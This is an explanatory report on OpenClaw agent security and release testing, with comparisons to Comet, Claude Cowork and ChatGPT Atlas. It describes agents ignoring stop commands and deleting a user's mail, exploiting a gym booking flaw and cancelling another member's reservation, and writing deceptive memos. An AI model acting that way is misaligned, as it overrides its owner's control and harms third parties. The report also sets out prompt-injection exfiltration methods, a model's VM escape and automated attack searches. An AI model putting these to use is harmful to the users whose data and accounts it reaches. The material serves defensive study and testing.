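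All four faults can occur when one part of the program relies on a decision that another part made earlier. Suwansathit and colleagues had found similar problems in the advisories from before mid-April.

### How long the fixes took to reach users

According to ClawBeat, the maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The word "actionable" leaves open whether they decided not to fix some findings.

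The auditors must have found these flaws by 30 August, when version 2026.8.1 came out, although ClawBeat's summary is dated 21 September. OpenClaw was not among the first participants that OpenAI named on 22 June. If it joined after that date, the process from search to release took less than ten weeks. ClawBeat does not date the individual reports, so how long each fix took is unknown.

Other projects in the program varied in how quickly they fixed flaws. Maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, merged eight fixes within hours. Work on critical flaws in the programming language PHP lasted about two months, according to OpenAI's October update, *Patch the Planet*. By November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues across 72 codebases, and maintainers had merged patches for 472 of them, or 23%. If OpenClaw fixed everything that needed fixing by September, it did better than most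 other projects in the program.

Even so, users could wait weeks for a finished fix. Rudolph attributed the nearly seven-week gap before version 2.0 to work on both the program and its release process. A fix finished in late July could therefore have taken a month to reach users of the stable channel. OpenClaw's main code is public, so if a developer had already merged the fix there, an attacker could have studied it while most users were still vulnerable.

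Version 2.0 delivered the fixes along with more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all those ever merged into OpenClaw. It also moved saved conversations into a SQLite database. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised owners to make a verified backup before upgrading, because conversations created afterward would not appear in an older version. Version 2026.7.33 gave owners on the extended-stable channel the same security fixes without the overhaul.

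### Setup, sharing and permissions in version 2.0

Version 2.0 began as an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. Setup now looks for AI subscriptions, keys and local models on the owner's computer, and tests the owner's choice before saving it. According to Pogorelec, setup also blocks a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. That check would have prevented some of the open control pages researchers found early in the year, at least for owners who used the guided setup.

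The main new feature, shared cloud sessions, came from the team's own needs. Rudolph wrote that OpenClaw had no way to bring a colleague into a task without losing the context the agent had built up. An owner or administrator can now let someone read a session, suggest changes, work in a draft or take part directly. Citing the project's documentation, Pogorelec reports that these access levels, like OpenClaw's team roles, are not a security boundary.

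Pogorelec also found limits to the new incognito mode, which leaves a conversation out of the normal saved history. The model provider still receives every message, and whoever runs the gateway can watch the conversation live. Separately, the faster browser app stores part of a transcript unencrypted in the user's browser profile, so another person with access to that profile on a shared computer might be able to read it.

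Each session can now have one of four permission levels, from read-only to full access, and only administrators can grant the highest. Existing sessions without a level keep the old global settings, so upgrading doesn't restrict them further. Owners who assume the new levels apply to every session may not realize this.

Plugin updates have a stricter default. If a new version of a plugin requests additional powers, OpenClaw keeps the old version available until the owner reviews the request. According to the maintenance notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the general option for answering "yes" to the updater's questions does not count as approval.

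### Whether OpenClaw encrypts secrets

Version 2.0 added a local Secret Store for passwords and access keys. OpenClaw states in its security notes that the values are "not encrypted at rest", so anyone with access to the files on disk can read them. OpenClaw relies on the operating system's folder permissions to protect them.

The new store does have a way to hide a secret from the model, which is easy to confuse with encryption. For a secret marked Protected, the process works roughly as follows:

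1. The agent prepares a web request that contains a stand-in for the key.
2. OpenClaw checks that the owner has approved the destination.
3. It replaces the stand-in with the real key as the request leaves the gateway.

The key never enters the model's context, so a hostile web page can't make the model repeat it in a chat. TechSpot described masked credential requests as keeping secrets out of chat history and the model's context. That is right for the requests OpenClaw supports, but the substitution works only for encrypted web traffic from commands on the gateway that use its proxy, and doesn't cover containers, remote machines or WebSockets. Secrets marked Agent-readable have less protection, because a command that receives one can print it or send it elsewhere.

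The lack of encryption matters more when the agent runs without a sandbox. The agent's commands then usually run under the same account as the gateway, which must be able to read the Secret Store, so a command could probably open the store directly and bypass the masking. In documentation from before version 2.0, OpenClaw similarly warned owners that the agent could read plaintext credentials in any file it could inspect.

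Encryption would protect the secrets if someone copied the disk or found an old backup. It would offer less protection from the agent itself, because the gateway has to decrypt secrets while the owner is away, and the key would probably be on the same machine. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping credentials in 1Password or HashiCorp Vault, both of which OpenClaw supports, and by running the agent in a sandbox.

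### When the sandbox is on

Reports that sandboxing was still off in version 2.0 are correct for ordinary use. OpenClaw's notes say that direct execution "remains the default", but they also describe several exceptions:

| Situation | Where commands or code run |
|---|---|
| An ordinary session | Directly on the machine, unless the owner turns on a sandbox |
| Preparing code from outside contributors | In the sandbox designated for untrusted code |
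| A new guest session that requires a sandbox | In a sandbox kept separate for each guest |
| A worker session on another machine | Directly on that machine, unless the owner chooses a container |

The entry for outside contributors' code seems to conflict with The Register's article, which described that sandbox as off by default, according to ClawBeat's summary. The word "designated" suggests that an administrator has to choose the sandbox first. If so, both accounts are right, because OpenClaw uses the sandbox once someone has set it up, but a new installation doesn't have one.

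A sandbox is also not a complete defense. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from a virtual machine used to contain agents, and the model succeeded three times. In the last escape, it combined three previously unknown flaws. The model was built for security work and was asked to escape, so this is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do so. Most owners would still be much safer with a sandbox.

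### The dispute over the defaults

The Register's headline about a "security dumpster fire" is fair about the sandbox, but it omits that the release fixed the audit's findings, blocked unauthenticated network installations, and made owners review plugins that requested more permissions. TechSpot also noted that sandboxing was off, but described the security improvements as big.

Rudolph's post explains why the project wanted simpler setup and shared sessions, but not why it left the sandbox off. One possible reason is that the project assumes the operator is trusted. Many people install OpenClaw so that it can use their files and programs, and a sandbox limits that access.

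This is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to someone who uses the agent alone and understands the risk. The case is weaker for shared sessions, where more people can introduce messages and files that the owner hasn't seen. OpenClaw could have required a sandbox whenever a second person joined. Much of the necessary code exists, because version 2.0 already lets administrators force a sandbox for people in certain roles.

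Another default favors convenience. OpenClaw automatically approves the pairing of some machines on a private network if it can verify their identity through SSH, a standard system for remote login. Owners who want to approve every machine themselves must turn this off. By contrast, automatic enrollment of browsers behind a trusted proxy is off by default.

### What an audit can show about later versions

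ClawBeat doesn't name the exact version that Trail of Bits examined, so an owner can't tell how much of version 2.0 the auditors saw. If developers merged version 2.0's pull requests evenly over the seven weeks before its release, they merged more than 300 a day, or over 2,000 during a one-week audit.

The audit is good evidence that OpenClaw contained 24 specific flaws and that the maintainers responded to them. It is weaker evidence that few other flaws remained, because no audit finds everything. It provides almost no information about code that developers wrote afterwards.

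An audit's conclusions can go out of date by the next release. In the notes for its next release, version 2026.8.2, OpenClaw announced that sessions outside a sandbox could now work with other sessions of the same agent by default. It advised people who share an agent to narrow this setting if necessary. An audit of the previous default would have assessed a more restricted program. The same release applied changes in workspace permissions to tasks already running, which addressed a weakness of the kind the audit had identified.

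Version 2026.9.1 followed with more than a thousand further pull requests. Fully auditing every release would be impractical at this pace, since at ten minutes per change, one person would have taken over a year just to read the changes in version 2.0.

Reviewing a selection of changes would be more realistic. OpenClaw's notes for version 2.0 list more than 400 changes under security and privacy, which one person could read in two or three weeks. But a reviewer who read only changes with that label would miss some important ones, such as the wider access between sessions in version 2026.8.2, which appeared among the upgrade instructions rather than the security fixes.

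Selecting changes by what they affect would be better. A security reviewer could read every change to approvals, identity, stored secrets, sandboxing or default permissions, whatever its label, and check each one for the four recurring faults. For example, the reviewer could check whether a helper agent keeps the original user's limits and whether withdrawing a permission stops a task already in progress.

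Automated tests could cover part of this work. Developers could write a test for each of the 24 confirmed flaws and run it on every new version, then search for the same mistake in other components. Trail of Bits has published tools that let engineers assign some regression checks to AI agents. Device pairing would be a sensible first target, because withdrawing a device's access has to work reliably and OpenClaw's September scorecard recorded no tests of any pairing feature.

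## Testing how an agent behaves before it is released

Tests for the flaws that Trail of Bits confirmed would show whether OpenClaw enforces its permissions, but not what an agent does with permissions its owner meant it to have. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent deleted her mail after she had told it to wait. It had legitimate access to the mailbox and was not under attack, so a vulnerability scan would have found nothing wrong.

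### How the agent came to delete Yue's mail

Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, posted a screenshot of her conversation with the agent, which Willison describes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands. One command was meant to trash all mail from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep, and a comment in it called this the "nuclear option". Yue then killed the agent's processes on her Mac mini. By then it had deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

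Yue blamed the loss of her instruction on compaction, the condensing of a long conversation. Weeks of success with her test inbox had made her overconfident, which she called a "rookie mistake". Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, call this kind of failure "instruction amnesia". They write that the agent deleted the entire inbox, which is more than the other accounts report.

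Compaction is a plausible cause but may not be the only one. Yue had earlier removed every line she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she had not worked out whether she had missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. It may not have read them until it had finished a series of commands.

The agent apologized and saved a rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still text that the model can fail to follow.

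A release test for this failure could work as follows:

1. Fill a test mailbox with enough invented mail to trigger compaction.
2. Ask the agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval.
3. Record every tool call, and fail the version if any call deletes or moves a message.
4. In some runs, send a stop message while the agent is working and count the commands it runs afterward.

The tool calls are better evidence than the agent's own summary, which may be wrong about what it did.

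### The same program with six models

Ordinary software tests usually give the same result if the code and input don't change. An agent's test results can vary because the model's output is partly random, and they also depend on which model the owner has chosen.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw's development version with six models in 47 adversarial scenarios, each allowing up to three conversational turns. The scenarios included instructions hidden in files, disguised commands and requests for administrator rights. The researchers then repeated them with an added layer that checked each tool call and could require human approval.

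| Model | Scenarios blocked without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The average defense rate of 17% covers only three scenarios, in which the agent tried to reach files outside its workspace. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly report it as the average across all 47 scenarios. The six overall rates without the layer average about 45%. DeepSeek's overall rate is also 17%, which makes the mistake easier.

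The correct figure of 17% mostly shows how rarely the models refused to open a file outside the "sandbox", which in this experiment was a designated folder. In the runs without the layer, the researchers logged shell commands that reached outside the folder but did not block them. The figure therefore doesn't measure OpenClaw's container sandbox. A properly configured container could block that access even if a model tried to open the file.

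In one scenario, the agent had to summarize a file containing a prompt injection. Claude and Qwen refused the hidden instructions in both rounds, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them in both. GPT's behavior differed between rounds. An owner who switches models to save money could therefore weaken the agent's defenses without installing anything new.

OpenClaw's maintainers can't test every model an owner might choose, but they could test the ones recommended during setup, publish the results for each, and repeat the tests when a provider updates a model.

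### Unclear instructions and broad goals

Many everyday requests are vague. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenClaw handles such requests in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*. They gave the agent 34 tasks, mostly adapted from existing safety tests, and judged each run on its full record of messages, tool calls and results. The agent used the model MiniMax M2.1 and ran commands on a real computer without a sandbox. When a task needed a logged-in account, the agent wrote the intended action to a file instead of carrying it out.

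An automated judge and human reviewers reached the same verdict on all 34 cases. The overall pass rate was 58.9%, with large differences between categories:

| Category | Judged safe | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate facts and tool results | 100% | None |
| Efficiency and harm to others | 75% | Drafting a law to persecute an invented race for a game |
| Honesty about its work | 71% | Writing a memo "based on" an empty PDF |
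| Resistance to manipulation | 57% | Sending a supplier a false excuse for a late payment |
| Broad goals | 50% | Deleting workspace files when told to "protect the environment" |
| Unclear instructions | 0% | Guessing which files to delete and which settings to overwrite |

The 58.9% pass rate matches the average of the six category rates, and no whole number of passes out of 34 gives that figure, so the researchers probably gave each category equal weight. The average also combines very different problems. The user asked for the false excuse and the fictional law, but nobody asked the agent to delete the workspace files.

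The last two rows matter most to someone worried about losing data. Each is based on only a few cases with one model, so 0% does not mean that OpenClaw always guesses. The result is still poor, because in every case the agent could have safely asked what the user meant.

Hu and colleagues suggest that stored memories of earlier file-handling tasks may have contributed to the "protect the environment" failure by leading the agent to interpret "environment" as its own workspace. But an instruction saved in memory to put honesty ahead of finishing the task substantially reduced deception in their tests.

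### Searching for attacks that fixed tests miss

A fixed set of scenarios can't cover every way of phrasing an attack. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing to automate the search for attacks. In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on many altered inputs and builds on those that produce new behavior. Conventional fuzzers often look for inputs that run new parts of the code. This works poorly for agents, because the same file-reading code runs whether the agent opens a recipe or a list of passwords. VeriGrey instead records which tools the agent calls and in what order.

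Each search starts with an ordinary user task and a set of harmful goals. A model writes hidden text related to the task, and VeriGrey places it where the agent will read it. If the agent carries out a harmful goal, VeriGrey saves the example for the developers. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps the text to modify later.

The team compared VeriGrey with a simpler search that ignored tool calls and did not tie the hidden text to the user's task. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, Slack, travel and banking, and allowed up to 100 agent runs for each of its 97 user tasks. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey got the agent to carry out 70.7% of the harmful goals, compared with 37.7% for the simpler search. The gains were smaller with Qwen-3 235B (81.7% against 67.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% against 36.8%). A goal counted if the agent carried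 it out at least once, so these figures do not measure how often a single attack succeeds.

VeriGrey searched for working versions of ten malicious skills on OpenClaw. It found them for all ten with Kimi K2.5 and for nine with Claude Opus 4.6.

Willison (2026) reported on a public challenge using Opus 4.6, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw test agent and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

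The two results are compatible. Irarrázaval had told his agent never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, whereas OpenClaw gives the text of an installed skill the same authority as the owner's instructions. VeriGrey could also use the record of tool calls to improve its next attempt. An agent that passes an email test may still be vulnerable to a malicious skill.

Testing only a fresh installation can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation with four models. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, but 64 to 74% of the time after the researchers tampered with one part of the agent's stored state, such as its knowledge or identity. Release tests should therefore include agents with old conversations, saved preferences and installed skills.

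### Shortcuts the owner did not approve

An agent can also cause harm by pursuing its owner's goal too eagerly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* describes a case from 30 April 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6 exploited faults in a gym's booking system. The agent's owner, the Australian software developer Andrew Bird, had asked it to book a class, and it found a way to book further ahead than the website allowed. When Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, then asked if it could move him up, the agent removed the person in first place.

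The security company Aikido recreated the case in August with an invented gym. The gym's website showed a seven-day booking limit that the server did not enforce, and the server let any member cancel another's reservation. Aikido ran ten conversations using OpenClaw 2026.4.1 and Opus 4.6, with the model's extended thinking turned off. The conversations totaled 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).

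The agent broke the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also canceled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own. None of the prompts included an instruction to exploit a flaw.

However, all ten opening prompts directed the agent to examine the site's API or backend, the parts of the service behind the web page. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) notes that several also mentioned the booking limit, and that Aikido published no comparison with a plain booking request. The result is good evidence that the agent would use a shortcut once a prompt had pointed it toward the backend, but it doesn't show how often the agent would do so after an ordinary request. Aikido expected extended thinking to make the model refuse more often.

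The two cancellations are the more worrying result, but ten runs give only a rough idea of how often they happen. By a standard statistical calculation, two failures in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

Aikido also sampled the model's choices at 16 decision points and found that, on average, the model made its most common choice 96.38% of the time. Small variations can add up over a long task. If each run had 16 independent choices with that probability, only about 55% of runs would follow the most common path throughout.

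By 25 August, OpenClaw had published 168 versions since the one Aikido tested. Repeating the experiment on a newer version with the same model would help show whether changes to OpenClaw had affected the results. Anthropic had already reported "overly agentic" behavior in Opus 4.6 when it released the model in February, so OpenClaw's maintainers had a reason to test for it.

### Agents that several people can instruct

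Most of these experiments involved one user, but a shared agent also has to handle people who want different things. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. They impersonated other people, tried to talk the agents into unsafe actions, used up the agents' resources, and planted instructions in outside material and in their memory.

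In his May post for OpenClaw, Steinberger acknowledged that the researchers had found "ugly failures" in six OpenClaw agents. He objected that the agents had administrator rights, broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, and that the paper presented the results as if this were the default setup. The researchers later added a short note to the paper acknowledging that guardrails were off.

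The objection is fair about the disabled guardrails, which make the study a poor guide to how often a normally configured agent would fail. The objection is weaker about the missing sandbox, because OpenClaw ran ordinary sessions without one by default, and so many owners were also running it unsandboxed.

The study is still useful evidence about shared agents. Its method is to find single counterexamples, which can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Steinberger's reply supports the main concern because it relies on the project's rule that each agent serves one trusted person.

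Release tests should also cover sharing, especially since version 2.0 made it easier. A test could add a second participant who claims to be the owner, asks for the owner's files, or tells the agent to ignore an earlier restriction. Testers should run it once with the default settings and once with the recommended ones, so that nobody can dismiss a failure as the result of an unusual setup.

### How many clean runs a release needs

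If an agent ignores an instruction to wait in 5% of runs, a ten-run test has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the problem.

In general, if a failure occurs with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To detect a 5% failure with 95% probability, a release gate must reduce the chance of missing it to 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The gate needs 59 runs and must stop the release if even one fails. Rarer failures require many more:

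| True failure rate | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed to detect it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Looked at the other way, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

Hu and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how likely an owner is to have at least one failure over many tasks. If each task has a 5% chance of going wrong, an owner who gives the agent 50 tasks has a 92% chance of at least one failure. Even if the chance per task is only 1%, the chance over 50 tasks is about 40%.

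The calculation applies only to the conditions that testers reproduce. Repeating Yue's test on her small inbox 59 or even 5,900 times would not have revealed a failure that occurred only with compaction. Similarly, the 6,000 emails sent to Irarrázaval's agent failed, but someone could still write a different email that works every time.

Running all 47 of Shan and colleagues' scenarios 59 times would take 2,773 runs per model. Each run has up to three turns, at a reported two to five seconds per turn, so the full set would finish in less than 12 hours even if run one at a time. A project that releases a version every three days could practically do this for at least one or two recommended models. Tests with a full mailbox would take longer and might have to be limited to the most serious failures.

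These tests would also need a different rule for reruns. OpenClaw already runs end-to-end agent tests on proposed changes, and its release process lets maintainers rerun a test up to twice if they think the failure was a fluke. If a behavior goes wrong in 5% of runs, a rerun will usually pass, even though the first failure was what the test was meant to find. Maintainers should count every run and set the acceptable number of failures in advance.

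A strict gate that allows no failures in 59 runs would stop even a version with a 1% failure rate about 45% of the time. That strictness is reasonable when the failure is deleting mail without permission, but maintainers might accept a few failures if the agent only formats a list badly.

Pre-release tests should also measure whether the agent completes legitimate tasks, since an agent that refuses everything would pass every safety test. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 0.04% of harmless but difficult requests, compared with 8.50% for the older Sonnet 4.5.

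### Confirmation prompts, undo and backups

Because testing can't find every rare failure, owners also need ways to stop or reverse a harmful action. For example, OpenClaw can be set to ask for approval before running shell commands. Unlike Yue's request, this rule is stored and checked outside the conversation, so compaction can't erase it.

The layer that Shan and colleagues added rates the risk of each tool call, holds risky ones until a person approves them, and refuses them if nobody answers in time. It blocked eight more scenarios with GPT 5.3 Codex but only one more with DeepSeek, whose defenses were the weakest. The layer checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps.

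The experiment did not include real operators either, and Shan and colleagues list a trial with them as future work. The results therefore don't show how a tired owner would respond to the thirtieth approval prompt of the day. No study appears to have measured how often OpenClaw owners approve prompts without reading them.

Many owners may well approve a harmful action when the request for it comes among many routine ones. Aikido's gym conversations averaged 113 messages and tool calls each. If a third of those had required approval, the owner would have faced nearly 40 prompts to arrange gym classes. Testers could measure the problem by placing one clearly harmful action among routine requests and counting how many volunteers approve it.

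Fewer and clearer prompts would probably work better. An owner is more likely to notice "Move 340 messages to the trash?" than a line of shell code that does the same thing. Steinberger's May post also describes an option between approving every request and approving none. Owners who use OpenAI's Codex through a plugin can have its Guardian feature assess individual actions.

Narrower access can make some prompts unnecessary. Yue's task only required the agent to read her mail, so a read-only login would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost her instruction.

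Undo is useful when the agent makes a mistake that nobody stops in time. Moving mail to the trash is safer than deleting it permanently, and saving a draft is safer than sending it. An owner can also keep backups of files where the agent can't change them. Otherwise an agent that misunderstands a request to free up space could delete the backups too.

Neither method works well once an action affects other people. When Bird asked his agent to restore the person it had removed from the waitlist, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. In one of Aikido's runs, the gym's system gave the canceled place to the next person on the waitlist, so restoring the original booking would have taken the place from that person.

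## Claude Cowork, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas: agents released by companies

OpenClaw's maintainers can recommend a model, a sandbox or an update, but each owner decides whether to follow the advice. A company that sells an agent makes many of these decisions for its customers and can change some of them after release. Three products show how much this control helps. Comet is a browser from the search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas was OpenAI's browser. Each had an assistant that could act on websites for the user. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Outsiders demonstrated prompt injection against all three, within two days of launch for Atlas and Cowork.

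### Comet's incomplete fixes

Brave, which makes a competing browser, found a flaw in Comet while studying how other companies had built their agents. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request.

In Brave's demonstration, the injected instructions were in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. After the user clicked the summary button, the agent looked up the user's e-mail address, read a one-time login code in their Gmail account, and posted both in a reply to the comment. An attacker could then have taken over the user's Perplexity account. The same-origin policy, which normally stops one website from reading another's data, gave no protection because the agent was logged in as the user.

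Brave's account gives these dates:

- 25 July 2025: Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity.
- 27 July: Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix.
- 28 July: Brave tests the fix and finds it incomplete.
- 13 August: in a final test, the flaw appears to be gone.
- 20 August: Brave publishes its findings. It later adds that further tests showed Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and that it has reported the problem again.

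Perplexity first responded about as quickly as OpenClaw fixed its January token flaw. But OpenClaw's flaw was a missing confirmation step, and anyone could read the new code to see that the step was there. Brave had to attack Comet again to check Perplexity's fix, so its result on 13 August showed only that the attacks it tried that day had failed. A company can also call a flaw fixed after blocking one demonstrated attack, while a tester finds that a reworded version still works.

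Brave had a commercial reason to criticize Comet, but it had recorded the flaw as apparently fixed before reversing that assessment. In October 2025, Willison wrote that he could not tell from another Brave post whether the vendors had fixed two newer flaws.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, and ask before sensitive actions such as sending mail. They also recommended keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident.

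### The file-theft flaw in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview". It can read, edit and create files in a folder the user gives it. Felix Rieseberg, a product manager, said the app took about a week and a half to build, and Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said Claude Code wrote nearly all of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* adds that the team already had prototypes and that Claude Code supplied much of the foundation. The short build time therefore probably applies more to the visible part of the app than to the whole agent.

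Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. The flaw was older than Cowork, so the rushed schedule did not create it. According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found it in Claude's chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but places it in Claude Code. On either account, Anthropic knew about the flaw before it gave Cowork access to people's folders.

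Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and blocked that machine's connections to most of the internet. It had to allow connections to Anthropic's API, which programs use to reach the model, but the API also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's account key, and the network filter allowed the upload because the API was on its allowlist. In the demonstration, the stolen file was a loan estimate containing parts of Social Security numbers, and the user was never asked to approve anything.

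PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In a separate test, it also stole customer records with Opus 4.5, a model known to resist injections better.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine in response. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the finished fix but did not say when users received it. A filter inside the virtual machine now allows requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session, so a request with an attacker's key is blocked even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Anthropic put the filter inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests.

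The company concluded that allowing an address also allows every function available there. OpenClaw's owners face the same problem whenever they allow a service that both supplies information and accepts uploads.

### The escape from Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic also stated in its May article that the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the host computer. On 23 July, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a way around this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the researchers used a flaw in Linux to gain full control inside the virtual machine, then reached the Mac's files through a writable connection to the host. Those files included login keys for other computers and cloud services. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were affected.

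Cowork may have changed between May and July, or the connection may have been hidden only from programs without full control. The second explanation would fit Anthropic's statement that four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms depended on the operating system inside the virtual machine. An intruder who controlled that system could have turned them off.

Wynne, in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*, quotes a news report that Anthropic closed the vulnerability submission as "informative" without issuing a fix. The same passage refers to users affected before a patch, which is hard to reconcile with there being no fix. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the problem partially mitigated because Anthropic now runs Cowork in the cloud by default. People who still run it on their own Macs have to tighten the settings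 themselves.

Running Cowork in the cloud should keep an escaped agent away from the rest of the user's Mac. It presumably also sends more of the user's work through Anthropic's servers, so some customers may have good reasons to keep running it locally.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI released Atlas for Macs on 21 October 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced an agent mode, available in preview to paying subscribers. The agent could click and type on websites where the user was logged in. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, it could not download files, run code in the browser or use saved passwords. A logged-out mode let it work without the user's accounts.

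Two days later, Fortune (2025) described an injection that used the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard on 28 October. This change addressed the same weakness, though the release notes do not link it to the published attack.

OpenAI was also building software to find injections before outsiders did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an attacking model searches for them:

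1. The attacker writes an injection intended to cause some harmful action, such as sending money.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, makes the attacker better at later searches.

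The fuzzing tool VeriGrey tracks only the agent's tool calls, whereas OpenAI's attacker also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. This reasoning may reveal why an attack failed as well as what the agent did.

In one example, the attacker put a malicious e-mail in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reported that the attacker could produce harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and had found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

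OpenAI trains the agent's model to ignore attacks that currently defeat it. Engineers also study records of these attacks to find changes to make outside the model, such as in monitoring or the model's safety instructions. OpenAI can add techniques from real attacks to the same process. By 22 December, it had given every Atlas user a newly trained model and stronger safeguards in response to a class of attack that its system had found.

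OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams aimed at people. An agent has to read untrusted pages to be useful, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug".

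The following June, the security company LayerX showed that simple attacks still worked. It presented requests for sensitive data as part of a game with its own rules. Atlas and Comet were among the products affected (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools in the test leaked data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

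### What a company can control after release

These companies had several means of limiting harm that a self-hosted project mostly lacks:

| Means | Documented example | At OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Anthropic opened Cowork to one group of customers at a time | Anyone could install the first public version |
| Forced updates | OpenAI moved all Atlas users to a new model | Owners choose when to update the program |
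| Remote shutdown | OpenAI set a date for Atlas to stop working | Old copies keep running |
| Control of both model and program | OpenAI retrained Atlas's model and changed its safeguards | Other organizations supply most of the models |

Releasing an agent in stages limits how many people a new flaw can hurt. Willison (2026) noted in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that at first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use Cowork. Anthropic added the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January, business plans on 23 January and Windows support on 10 February (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026).

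Two days before Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers, PromptArmor published its demonstration that the program could leak files. Anthropic has not said whether it had fixed the flaw before widening access. It also staged the release by price and operating system rather than by risk. A more cautious first stage could have limited Cowork to copies of files or blocked its internet access.

Nobody knew how many owners had installed OpenClaw's January fix, a problem that forced updates avoid. OpenAI can change a model on its servers for everyone at once, but the parts of a program on the user's computer may still need a separate update.

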